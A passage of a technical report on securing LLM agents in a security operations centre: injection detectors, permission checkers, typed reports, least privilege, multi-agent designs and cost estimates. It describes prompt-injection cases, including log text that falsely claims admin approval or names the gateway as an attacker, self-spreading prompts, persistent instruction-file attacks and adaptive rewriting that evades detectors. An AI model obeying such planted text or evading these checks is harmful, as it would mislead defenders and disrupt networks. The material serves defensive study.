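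In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, no detector flagged a harmless line. This alone does not show that the detectors work well, because a detector that almost never flags anything will also raise few false alarms.

These attackers did not adapt their texts to the detector. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against a program that does, rewriting a planted text after each failure within a small number of attempts. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injection, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the attack success rate rose to 28.0% when the program rewrote the texts. Some defences still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model.

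Other studies also find that tests with fixed texts are too easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that planted text still manipulates models when attacking agents share notes while searching for wording that works.

A detector can still catch crude manipulation attempts and warn the SOC that someone is targeting its agent. The agent should not gain extra authority just because the detector has raised no alarm.

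### Letting agents write new defences

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can keep a detector up to date. The system starts with 24 checks, which are either fixed rules or instructions for a language model. When an attack gets through, an agent studies it alongside similar earlier attacks and writes a new check. Software then tests the check on known attacks and harmless texts, and rejects it if it misses too many of the former or flags too many of the latter.

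One benchmark contains attacks that alter facts instead of giving orders. In one attack, a file lists a genuine security contact and then gives the attacker's address in a later status field. With only the original library, these attacks succeeded about 78% of the time on average across three agents. After CAITLYN added four checks, the rate fell to about 39%.

The drop overstates how well CAITLYN handles unfamiliar attacks, because the agents wrote those checks after seeing the attacks that had got through. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues withheld half of the 200 cases from the agents. Detection of the unseen cases rose from 16% to 30%, while false alarms stayed at 1.6% of harmless texts. The agents produced four usable checks when they received the missed attacks one family at a time, but none when they received them all at once.

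The researchers also let an attacker read the four checks from the first test and make five attempts to rewrite each blocked text. Of the 113 blocked texts, 38 got through after rewriting. Another 50 could not get through because the attack needed an address or other detail that the checks detected. One more update to the checks caught all 38 rewritten texts, but raised false alarms on harmless texts from 0.4% to 2.0%. A SOC that scanned 10,000 harmless records a day would get about 160 more false alarms daily.

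False alarms could be a bigger problem in a SOC than in these tests, which used coding and general assistant agents. CAITLYN wrongly flagged between 13% and 19% of one set of harmless conversations that resembled attacks, and many harmless security records also resemble attacks.

CAITLYN also fails open by default, so if a scan crashes or takes too long, the agent receives the text unscanned. It scans only the beginning and end of very large inputs, so it may miss text planted in the middle. These choices keep an assistant responsive, but a SOC may prefer to hold unscanned text for an analyst.

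### Checking tool calls outside the model

A defender can also let the model read the planted text but check the actions it then attempts. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that gives each task its own permissions. A language model reads the user's request, decides which tools are relevant and restricts their inputs. It may revise these rules as results arrive. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules, so persuasive text cannot make the checker allow a call that breaks them.

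The weak point is the model that writes the rules, because planted text in a tool result could cause it to widen them. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Progent uses a logic solver to detect changes that would expand the agent's privileges, and these changes need approval.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent independently on chat, banking and office tasks. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it did no better. The paper tried only one such attack, handmade and run on a relatively weak open model, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

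With this protection, the agent completed 20.8% of the chat tasks instead of 47.5%, and 28.5% of the office tasks instead of 56.3%. No attack on the office tasks had succeeded even without Progent, so there it roughly halved task completion with no measurable security benefit. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls. A SOC agent that performs the same few tasks every day could avoid some of the lost performance and extra computation by using rules that a person writes once.

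### PocketAgents and the typed report

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives its agents no tool that changes the network. An agent can only search telemetry, with limits on the number of searches and results, and then submit a report with fixed fields. These include whether the agent confirmed an attack, the target and the requested action. Ordinary software checks that the required fields are present and of the right type, and that the requested action is on that agent's approved list. A separate component carries out the action only if the report passes these checks.

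The researchers tested this in a simulated company network under an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for traffic to the attacker's control server, and the other for stolen data leaving the network. The only approved action was to block a network connection. Each agent ran three times with each of three models, for 18 trials in all.

| Model | Attack contained | Report failed validation | Valid report, no action |
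|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the block took effect between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received the case. The attack got no further than the first machine, and no files were lost. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

All four validation failures happened because the model's final answer did not contain the form. In its failed trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku submitted eight forms during the investigation but left the form out of its final answer. The software ignores earlier forms because the agent may have revised its conclusions since.

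Rejecting a malformed report prevents an unclear action but lets the attack continue. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately causing malformed reports (denial of analysis), so a rejected report should go straight to an analyst as an urgent case.

### The wrong choice of a permitted action

A list of approved actions stops an agent from doing anything else. If planted text persuades a PocketAgents agent to install a program or widen an account's permissions, the software has no such action to run. But the list cannot stop the agent from blocking the wrong address, because blocking addresses is an approved action. In Nguyen's tests, the action that cut off the organisation was a routine firewall block aimed at the gateway.

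In one PocketAgents trial, a single server address carried legitimate monitoring traffic on one port and the attacker's control traffic on another. The agent blocked only the malicious port. Blocking the whole address would also have used an approved action, but it would have cut off the monitoring.

All 13 blocks in the trials hit the right target. But the trials contained no planted text and no runs without an attack, so they do not show how often an agent would block something innocent. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that a misled agent could still reach the wrong conclusion. They propose also checking that the target appears in the telemetry the agent retrieved. The current version makes this check only after a trial ends.

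This check would stop an agent from blocking an address it had invented. It would be weaker against planted text, because an attacker who writes the gateway's address into a log entry thereby puts it in the telemetry. Nguyen's defence is stronger here because it accepts the target only from fields that outsiders cannot fill. Even those fields can mislead the agent, because an intruder can make a compromised machine connect to a business partner's server, and the sensor will correctly record the connection.

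### Privileges, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides it into five levels. The table applies them to a triage agent.

| Level | What to restrict | Example for a triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tools the agent can see | It can search logs but has no firewall tool. |
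| Step | The tools available at each step | It can look up a file only after a search has returned one. |
| Arguments | The objects a tool can act on | It can search only the machines involved in the alert. |
| Data | The information a tool returns | The search removes passwords and access keys. |
| Delegation | The access passed to a helper agent | A helper that reads one script cannot search the logs. |

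A read-only role is the simplest of these restrictions. As Shah notes, an agent that can only read logs and describe resources cannot be used to gain privileges or run an attacker's code, whatever it reads. This is much safer than an instruction not to execute fixes, which a model may ignore. But a read-only agent can still give a misleading report. It can also leak data if it chooses the addresses for outside lookups, because the address can contain the data.

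Credentials need the same separation. If the triage agent holds a key that only permits searches, and another component holds the key for isolating machines, text that manipulates the agent cannot make it use the isolation key. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task does not need.

Agents can also combine their access, a risk that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. For example, one agent might read employees' mailboxes while another posts updates to a supplier's ticket system. Neither can leak email alone, but they can together if the first passes text to the second.

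Tight permissions also cause problems. An agent that cannot search a neighbouring machine may miss the intruder's next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongly denied requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented. It also warns that systems that derive permissions from a written task can misinterpret ambiguous wording, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more access than the user intended.

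A sandbox limits the damage when an agent has to execute something. The tool in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* needs one because it runs code that a model wrote after reading sample log lines. For logs that outsiders can write to, the paper also suggests removing suspicious text from the samples, having a person review the code before it runs on critical logs, and generating the code several times and comparing the results.

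In the Friendly Fire attack, a sandbox with no credentials or network access would have left the hostile program with little to steal and no way to send it out. The agent would still have wrongly judged the program safe. A sandbox confines code, but its text output can still carry planted instructions to the next model.

### Separating planning from untrusted data

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* concludes that least privilege is necessary but has to be combined with a separation of instructions from data. A system called CaMeL makes this separation with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

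1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. The reading model examines untrusted data and extracts values from it, but it has no tools and cannot send instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a policy.

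Suppose an analyst asks which address the shell on the web server contacted and which other machines contacted that address. The plan would be to fetch the command line, have the reading model extract the address, and search the network records for it. Text planted in the command line might make the reading model return the wrong address, but it could not add a step that changes the firewall. A policy could also block any firewall change based on an address from a command line.

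According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with little change in the number of tasks completed. Those results may not hold for incident response, where the next step depends on what the last search found. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences which rely on policies or expected behaviour are not easily applied to such open-ended work.

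A SOC could still use the method for common alerts whose handling steps it already knows, such as reported phishing emails. Even then, if planted text makes the reading model return "harmless" for a real attack and the plan is to close harmless alerts, the system will follow its plan correctly and close the alert.

### A layered design

Suppose the company with the compromised web server wants an agent to triage its alerts and contain clear attacks within a minute or two. A reasonable design has five parts.

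1. A cleaning step replaces usernames, browser names and other outside text with labels. It keeps command lines and scripts, because they are evidence.
2. A reading model without tools examines each command line and answers fixed questions, such as whether the command downloads a file and from which address.
3. A triage agent receives the cleaned records and these answers. It has a read-only credential, runs in a sandbox without internet access, and finishes with a typed report.
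4. An enforcement component holds the credentials for changing the network. It is ordinary software and contains no language model. It accepts three actions: isolating the machine that raised the alert, blocking for one hour an outside address that the machine's sensor recorded, and closing an alert. It refuses to act against the gateway, the name servers or the login servers, and it keeps all high-severity alerts open.
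5. If a report is missing or invalid, or requests a forbidden action, the alert goes to an analyst with the reason.

Closing an alert belongs on the list of actions because a wrong closure can do as much damage as a wrong block. The enforcement component should also send the agent an explicit refusal. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes experiments in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because they trusted the data.

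The table follows six attempts by the intruder through this design.

| The intruder's attempt | What stops or limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A username tells the agent to block the gateway. | The cleaning step replaces the username. | The setup may have missed a field. |
| A command line tells the agent to install a program. | The enforcement component has no such action. | The agent may still write a misleading report. |
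| A command line presents the gateway as the attacker's server. | The enforcement component refuses to block the gateway. | Another important machine may be missing from the protected list. |
| A command line claims that an administrator approved the activity. | High-severity alerts stay open. | The agent may close a less severe alert that was real. |
| A script contains text that makes a model refuse to continue. | The alert goes to an analyst. | Containment takes longer. |
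| The web server connects to a business partner's address. | The block ends after an hour. | The company loses contact with the partner for that hour. |

The fourth and sixth attempts succeed at least partly. In the fourth, if the agent wrongly decides that an alert is harmless, it requests no containment, and the enforcement component has nothing to check. The layers that control actions therefore offer little protection against hidden detections. In the sixth, every record is accurate and the action is permitted, so the agent can avoid the mistake only if it knows that the address belongs to a partner.

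No published study has tested this exact combination. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* describes a similar design, in which a decoder cleans logs before the model reads them and a set of checks, called Action Rails, screens the model's decision. Its test attacks included eight direct attempts to override the model's instructions. Attacks disguised as repairs would be a harder test than these.

A defender should not estimate the overall risk by multiplying the layers' failure rates, because the layers can fail together. If a detector and a model each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But a planted repair that looks routine can get past the detector for the same reason it misleads the model, so the real figure could be close to 10%. Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A list of protected machines, for example, does not depend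 on how convincing the planted text is. The tester should run each attack against the whole design, then switch off one layer at a time to see which layers stopped it.

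## Choosing between one agent, a team and a trained policy

The company with the compromised web server could give its whole defence to one LLM agent, divide it among a team of them, or leave part of it to a trained policy or fixed rules. Agents in a team can pass an attacker's text from one to the next. A trained policy cannot follow instructions in text, but it may defend badly against an attacker who behaves differently from the one it trained against.

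### Why defenders divide the work

Some networks need more than one agent. If a remote site loses its connection to headquarters, an agent at headquarters cannot protect it. Large organisations also split their networks into subnets and limit the traffic between them, so an agent in one subnet may be unable to monitor the others.

Defenders also divide work by role, which means each agent needs fewer tools, records and privileges. PocketAgents, for example, used separate agents for control traffic and stolen data.

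Agents in a team have to exchange messages, because each knows about the others only what they report. A message can get lost, the recipient can misread it, and an attacker who has manipulated the sender can influence its contents. A single agent avoids these problems, but all the evidence enters one context, where one planted text can affect every later decision.

### The simulated network in CAGE Challenge 4

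CAGE Challenge 4 tests a defence divided among five agents. Its simulated organisation has a headquarters and two field networks. Each field network has two zones, each protected by its own agent, and the fifth agent protects all three zones at headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network. Simulated employees use the systems and occasionally fall for a phishing email, which gives the attacker access to a random machine.

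Each defender sees only its own zones and can broadcast eight bits to the others at every step. An episode has three phases, each with different permitted connections between zones. Analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two steps, removing a malicious process takes three, and restoring a machine takes five, during which the machine is out of service.

All five defenders share one score, which starts at zero and falls as employees lose service or the attacker disrupts systems. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports a score of −6,592.68 for a team that does nothing.

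### LLM agents and trained policies in one team

Castro and colleagues compared four teams in this simulator: five inactive defenders, five LLM agents, five trained policies, and a mixed team with an LLM agent at headquarters and trained policies in the other zones. The trained policies were versions of KEEP, a strong entry in the original competition. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections.

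The challenge does not define what the eight bits mean, so the researchers wrote their own format.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit for each defender's network. A 1 means that the sender has detected malicious activity coming from that network. |
| 5 and 6 | The state of the sender's own network: 00 for no compromise, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for a compromise at user level, 11 for one at administrator level. |
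| 7 | A 1 means that the sender is still carrying out an action. |

For example, the message 10000101 means that the sender has detected malicious activity from defender 0's network, has a user-level compromise in its own network and is busy. The message is too short to carry a planted instruction. However, the recipient has to know what each position stands for and who sent the message.

Castro and colleagues found that the LLM agents sometimes misread messages from other defenders. In several cases the model named the wrong sender, such as defender 4 instead of defender 3, and it also misread levels of compromise. The LLM agent removed processes or blocked traffic when other defenders reported a possible compromise, so a misread message could lead it to take a sensible action in the wrong place. Ordinary software could decode the message bits into a sentence before the model reads them,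 which would probably prevent many of these errors.

The researchers used the simulator's standard attacker and four variants. One variant scanned the network aggressively, another scanned it stealthily, a third prioritised disrupting critical systems, and the fourth prioritised degrading the services that employees use. Each experiment consisted of two episodes of 500 steps. The table shows the average scores of teams with only one kind of defender.

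| Team | Average score | Standard deviation | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained policies | −493 | 95.9 | 45.2 seconds |
| Five LLM agents (GPT-4o-mini) | −2,547.2 | 498.8 | 4,704.6 seconds |

The LLM team lost about five times as many points as the trained policies and took 104 times as long, not counting the time needed to train the policies. GPT-4o-mini was the fastest model tested. In the mixed team, o3-mini scored best of the language models but took the longest to run.

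The LLM team scored worse than no defence against the attacker variant that prioritised disruption. Castro and colleagues blame the scoring, because this attacker gained high privileges but disrupted only a few machines. The score penalises lost service but ignores how much of the network the attacker controls, so leaving the attacker alone brought a relatively small penalty. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of security, but outages caused by its own defender also harm a real organisation, so the result is still a warning about unnecessary responses.

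The trained policies had one advantage in the comparison because they had learned from the score. The researchers deliberately left the scoring rules out of the LLM's prompt to see how it would act in a realistic incident. The prompt they chose may also not have suited GPT-4o-mini. In earlier tests, the model averaged −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with the chosen prompt format, which used examples and the role of a cybersecurity expert.

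These models are now outdated, so the score of −2,547.2 does not show what a current model could do. There appears to be no published CAGE 4 score for an LLM defender built on a newer model. Later comparisons use other tests. Orange's *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware*, for example, contains the code for comparing LLM defenders with a trained policy in the CybORG++ simulator.

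### What the score measures

Rice and colleagues audited the benchmark by rerunning two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert uses an expert rule to coordinate several trained policies. Other researchers use both as reference defenders because their code is public. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the original competition, and none of the four teams above it released code.

The audit found that the simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders it to restore a machine, a penalty that the scoring tables do not list. At the standard setting, this penalty accounts for most of the score difference between the two defenders.

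| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score over 100 episodes | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restore orders per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to the restore charge | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score without the check for busy agents | −286.90 | −282.41 |

The last row shows the effect of a second problem. If a defender receives a new order while still carrying out an action, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error, but still deducts a point if the order was to restore a machine. The observations described in the challenge's documentation do not show whether a defender is busy, but KEEP and H-MARL Expert both have code that checks. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, it carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes but lost 146 more points.

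Scores are also noisy. These policies choose each action at random from learned probabilities, and the official test fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those used to choose actions. At the standard setting, those choices accounted for 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the competition. The way a policy picks its actions matters even more, as KEEP's score fell to −552.22 when it always took the most probable action.

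Rice and colleagues did not rerun the experiment by Castro and colleagues, so the effect of the noise on its scores can only be inferred. The noise is unlikely to have changed which team won. The audit's figures imply that KEEP's average over two episodes has a standard error of about 45 points at the standard setting, and about 230 against a harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues built. Both are small compared with the gap of 2,054 points between the two teams, although an LLM team's scores may vary more than KEEP's. The finding that the LLM team did worse than no defence is less certain, because it concerns only one attacker.

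The penalty for restoring machines probably does not explain the gap either. The LLM agent whose actions Castro and colleagues examined avoided restoring machines, while KEEP normally restores them often, so removing the penalty might widen the gap.

Discarded orders probably affected the LLM agents. The prompt gave them no option to wait, and Rice and colleagues describe a group of 101 out of 499 steps in which the model typically wrote that a decoy was still in progress and ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator would have discarded such orders. Nobody has measured how many points the agents lost this way, and the direct loss may be small, since discarding an order to analyse a machine carries no penalty and leaves the decoy in progress. The larger risk is that the model plans its next step as if the analysis had taken place.

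### Attackers trained against the defender

A trained policy can look strong because it has faced only one kind of attacker. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an attacker that learns, using three language models. The first summarises the logs of earlier attacks, the second plans a strategy, and the third turns the plan into a program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. The simulator runs the program against the defender and rewards the planning model when the attack gains privileges or disrupts systems.

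Only the planner, a small model with seven billion parameters, learns. The researchers trained a separate planner against each defender, then tested each one over 500 episodes. The table shows the defenders' scores in CAGE Challenge 4.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Planner before training | Planner after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −498.74 | −2,083.68 |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −598.09 | −849.85 |
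| HMARL4, another version of H-MARL | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL, five policies trained on local observations | −171.09 | −435.84 | −1,716.73 |

KEEP's losses rose about tenfold. The weakness also appeared in another simulator, CyberWheel, where the trained attacker reduced a defender's reward from 4,574.59 to 35.70.

One simple strategy of the learned attacker was to favour machines on which it already had high privileges, whereas the standard attacker gives every machine equal priority. Rice and colleagues wrote a similar attacker by hand, without a language model. It gains full control of machines faster, keeps returning to them and spends more of its time disrupting services. It raised the losses of both reference defenders about sixfold. A small change in the attacker's priorities was enough to cause most of the damage, which suggests that the policies had learned to counter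 the habits of one script.

These attackers could practise repeatedly against an unchanging copy of the defender, which a real intruder may not be able to do. Such practice is realistic against KEEP, whose code is public, and perhaps against a commercial product that an attacker can buy. It is less realistic against a policy that an organisation trains privately and updates often. Masukawa and colleagues did not test an LLM defender, so their results do not show that one would resist these attacks better.

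### How planted text spreads through a team

The messages between LLM agents are usually free text, which can carry instructions. Suppose the company divides its defence among a triage agent, a coordinator and a response agent. Text planted in the web server's command line could then spread as follows:

1. The command line contains a false claim that an administrator approved the activity.
2. The triage agent reads the claim and repeats it in its summary.
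3. The coordinator receives the summary as a colleague's finding. Nothing in it shows which words came from the intruder.
4. The coordinator tells the response agent to leave the server alone and saves the conclusion in the team's shared memory.
5. When the server raises another alert, the triage agent finds the saved conclusion and closes the alert.

The response agent never reads the command line, so cleaning the logs it receives would not help. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces such failures to agents treating each other's messages as trusted reasoning by default. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), helper agents usually carry out a coordinator's instructions without checking them. An attacker who manipulates one low-privilege helper can therefore reach the others through the coordinator.

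Agents may also trust each other more than they trust outside text. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that resisted malicious requests sent to them directly complied when the same requests came from another agent. A SOC that tests each agent separately could therefore underestimate the risk to the team.

In the example, the false claim spreads because agents repeat it as fact. An instruction can also tell the agent reading it to copy it into further messages. Xu and colleagues describe such an attack, Prompt Infection, in which a manipulated agent copies the malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. The survey of threats and defences describes a version that uses an image. In a simulation, one manipulated image given to a single agent spread to more than one million others. A SOC team has far fewer agents, so that figure is a poor guide to how much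 damage to expect, but a self-copying message could reach every member after a few exchanges.

An attacker can also stop a whole team's analysis without leading it to a false conclusion. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes CORBA, an attack in which harmless-looking instructions make agents send each other useless messages until they can no longer cooperate. Limiting the number of messages per case and alerting an analyst when the team reaches the limit would at least reveal the problem.

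A team is harder to recover after an attack than a single agent. In experiments for *INFA-Guard* (2026), a team still failed after researchers found and repaired the agents that started the attack, because other agents that had already been misled kept spreading harmful information. Planted text can also survive a restart. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that writes itself into a file the agent loads as instructions at the start of every session. After an incident, a SOC should therefore restore instruction files from a clean copy, discard what the team has saved since the planted text arrived, and review the alerts the team closed in that time.

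Restricting messages slows the spread but can also make a team less useful, as research cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* found. The eight-bit message is an extreme case, with no room for an instruction but also no way to describe an unfamiliar attack. A typed report could hold more. It could name the machine, give a finding from a fixed list and point to the original log record, which the recipient can check if its role allows it to read untrusted text. The recipient would not have to rely on the sender's wording, although a manipulated sender could still report a false finding.

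### What speaks for each choice

*COHORT* (2026) distinguishes between agents that follow scripts, agents that plan from a model of the network, agents that learn by reinforcement and agents that use a language model. The table compares the options a SOC is most likely to consider.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | They act quickly and predictably, and planted instructions cannot persuade them. | They miss unfamiliar attacks and may respond to every false alarm. |
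| Trained policy | It acts quickly and can learn to weigh a response against the disruption it causes. | It needs a realistic simulator and may fail against an unfamiliar attacker. |
| One LLM agent | It can interpret unfamiliar evidence and needs no messages from other agents. | It is slow, and one planted text can affect the whole investigation. |
| Team of LLM agents | It can cover separate networks, and each member needs few privileges. | Errors and planted text can spread through messages. |
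| Fixed rules or a trained policy, with an LLM agent for investigation | Routine responses stay fast and continue if the LLM fails. | The two parts can give conflicting orders. |

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with trained policies on a more realistic network than the one in CAGE Challenge 4. The evaluation used 37 virtual machines, simulated employees and an automated attacker that needed about two hours to reach its goals. The defenders could shut down a machine or cut it off from other subnets.

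The hand-written rules blocked the attacker but caused a lot of downtime because they acted on every alert. One trained policy consistently had lower total costs than the rules. It learned in a simulator, and its design allows it to handle new machines without retraining. Five people with experience of log analysis had the lowest costs and handled false alarms better than any automated defender. This supports keeping people involved where a false alarm would be expensive, but the study did not include an LLM agent.

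Training a policy also carries a risk that fixed rules avoid, because the same training program can produce better or worse policies on different runs. Rice and colleagues ran a repaired version of KEEP's training program three times, and the runs ended with average scores of −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. An organisation would need to train several policies and test each one, including against attackers it did not use in training. Rice and colleagues know of no response policy trained by reinforcement learning that defends a production network.

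Some direct evidence supports combining fixed rules with an LLM. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on two live networks built for security exercises, using seven attacks modelled on real intrusions. The fixed rules respond immediately to known threats. An LLM in the background looks for connections across machines and over time, and adds actions where the rules have failed or include no response.

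In one of these attacks, the evidence was too noisy for a rule to act on. The rules alone lost all five targets they were meant to protect, while the combined system lost none. In another, the rules ended each of the attacker's sessions but let the attacker log in again with the same stolen credential. The LLM detected the repetition and restricted the credential. Boboila and colleagues report that adding the LLM never weakened the response to attacks that the rules could already contain.

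The LLM worked well only because other software first reduced the logs to short indicators of an attack. When it received raw logs, its precision fell to 3.8%, and even the best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up with them. Dividing the work this way also limits denial of analysis, because the rules still respond if the model refuses to answer or its provider is unavailable.

Boboila and colleagues excluded attacks on the defender itself, so their results do not show how BlueSTAR handles text planted by an attacker. Its LLM receives some detector output as ordinary language, which could include an attacker's words if the detectors quote them.

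An LLM can also help train a policy before deployment. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advice from an LLM speeds up training in CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier, single-defender version of the benchmark. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a small policy learns from an LLM and then defends the network. If the finished policy runs without the LLM, it stays fast and cannot follow instructions in a log, but it could still have the weaknesses that Masukawa and colleagues exploited.

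*Ask the Expert* (2026) adds two precautions that would also suit a live system. Software checks the LLM's advice before using it and discards outdated advice about a machine.

For the company with the web server, fixed rules are sensible for a few urgent, reversible actions, such as isolating a machine that shows an unmistakable sign of compromise. One LLM agent can investigate the remaining alerts, using cleaned records and limited privileges. The company has a reason to add more agents if parts of its network must be defended independently, or if separating privileges requires more than one. A trained policy could replace some of the rules later if the company can build a good simulator of its network.

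When two parts of a defence can give orders, each needs feedback on whether its orders took effect. Rice and colleagues tested a simple supervising program that sent KEEP and H-MARL Expert orders to restore specific machines. When the program didn't check whether the defenders were busy, KEEP carried out 60.5% of its orders and H-MARL Expert 35.8%. When it waited until they were free, both carried out about 99%. A SOC that lets an LLM agent direct other software should have that software confirm, reject or queue each order and report the outcome to the agent.

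## Estimating cost and delay

An LLM agent that investigates alerts is of little use if its verdict arrives after the damage is done, or if the organisation can only afford to run it on a fraction of its alerts. Before deployment, a SOC can estimate the agent's delay and cost from how often it calls its model, how long each call takes and how much text each call processes.

### Time per decision

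In CAGE Challenge 4, Castro and colleagues found average running times of 4,704.6 seconds for five LLM agents and 45.2 seconds for five trained policies, a 104-fold gap. These times give a first estimate of the time per decision, since each defender chose one action per step. The estimate has two possible values because the paper does not specify whether the averages cover one 500-step episode or both episodes.

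| Reading of the paper | Decisions | LLM agent | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time covers one episode | 2,500 | 1.9 seconds | 0.018 seconds |
| The time covers both episodes | 5,000 | 0.9 seconds | 0.009 seconds |

Both values include the simulator's work and assume that the agents took turns. Castro and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini took 150 times as long as a trained policy to choose an action. The ratio for the whole run is probably lower because both teams spent the same time on the simulation.

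A delay of one or two seconds would be acceptable in most incidents, but these decisions were much simpler than an investigation. Each took a single call, in which the model received fixed instructions and the current observation, with no history and no searches. An investigating agent makes several calls and waits for a search after most of them. If the calls run one after another, the time from alert to action is roughly

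T = w + k(c + q) + a,

where w is the wait before the agent starts, k is the number of calls, c is the average time per call, q is the average time for the search that follows, and a is the time for approving and carrying out the action.

With the default settings of Google's triage agent, w accounts for five of the roughly six minutes between alert and verdict, so a faster model could save only part of the remaining minute.

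In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured investigation time more directly. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM and gave each agent one alert at a time. Their own system, AIDA, averaged 12.7 seconds and 4.3 searches per alert.

Whether a five-minute wait is acceptable depends on the attack. PocketAgents confined simulated ransomware to one machine by blocking it within 76 seconds, so five minutes could be too long for ransomware. The automated attacker in the cyber range evaluation by Nyberg and colleagues needed about two hours, which leaves time for both an agent and a person to respond.

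The SOC also needs enough capacity to run investigations in parallel. The average number in progress equals the alert arrival rate multiplied by the time each investigation takes. At 10,000 alerts a day, an agent that takes 12.7 seconds per alert has 1.5 investigations in progress on average, and one that takes 60 seconds has seven. Alerts arrive in bursts, so the system must be able to run more than the average at once.

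Claims about time saved need checking too. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that triage took 6.0 minutes with an LLM agent and 7.5 minutes with fixed rules, but the times were simulated and the test used only six synthetic alerts.

### Counting tokens

Model providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for those it writes. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software normally sends the whole history again each time.

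Suppose the first call reads s tokens of instructions and alert data, and every call adds d tokens to the history, including the model's own output and the search result. The second call then reads s + d tokens, the third s + 2d, and the last of k calls s + (k − 1)d. Together they read

ks + dk(k − 1)/2 tokens.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so a long investigation costs disproportionately more than a short one.

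In a team of n agents, suppose each agent sends a message of m tokens to all the others in every round. Each agent then receives n − 1 messages per round, so d rises to d + (n − 1)m. The whole team reads

n[ks + (d + (n − 1)m)k(k − 1)/2] tokens.

The messages account for n(n − 1)mk(k − 1)/2 of these tokens, a number that grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that token use grew quadratically with team size in experiments on general question answering.

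The table's example uses s = 5,000, d = 1,000, k = 20 and m = 300, with 500 output tokens per call, including any message. A SOC should replace these assumed token counts with figures from its own trial runs.

| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added to each history per call | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Tokens read by each agent | 290,000 | 518,000 |
| Tokens read in total | 290,000 | 2,590,000 |
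| Tokens written in total | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Reading, at $4 per million | $1.16 | $10.36 |
| Writing, at $20 per million | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Total per investigation | $1.36 | $11.36 |

The reading price matches that of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of late 2026. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for stored text on this model and says this is 5% of the normal price, which implies a normal price of $4. The writing price is assumed to be five times the reading price, as it is for Claude Sonnet 5, which is priced at $2 for reading and $10 for writing.

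A team's cost depends on how well the task divides among its agents. This team costs more than eight times as much as the single agent, partly because each member makes 20 calls. If the work divided perfectly, each member would make only four calls, and the team would cost about $0.86, less than the single agent, because no history would grow long.

### What lowers the bill

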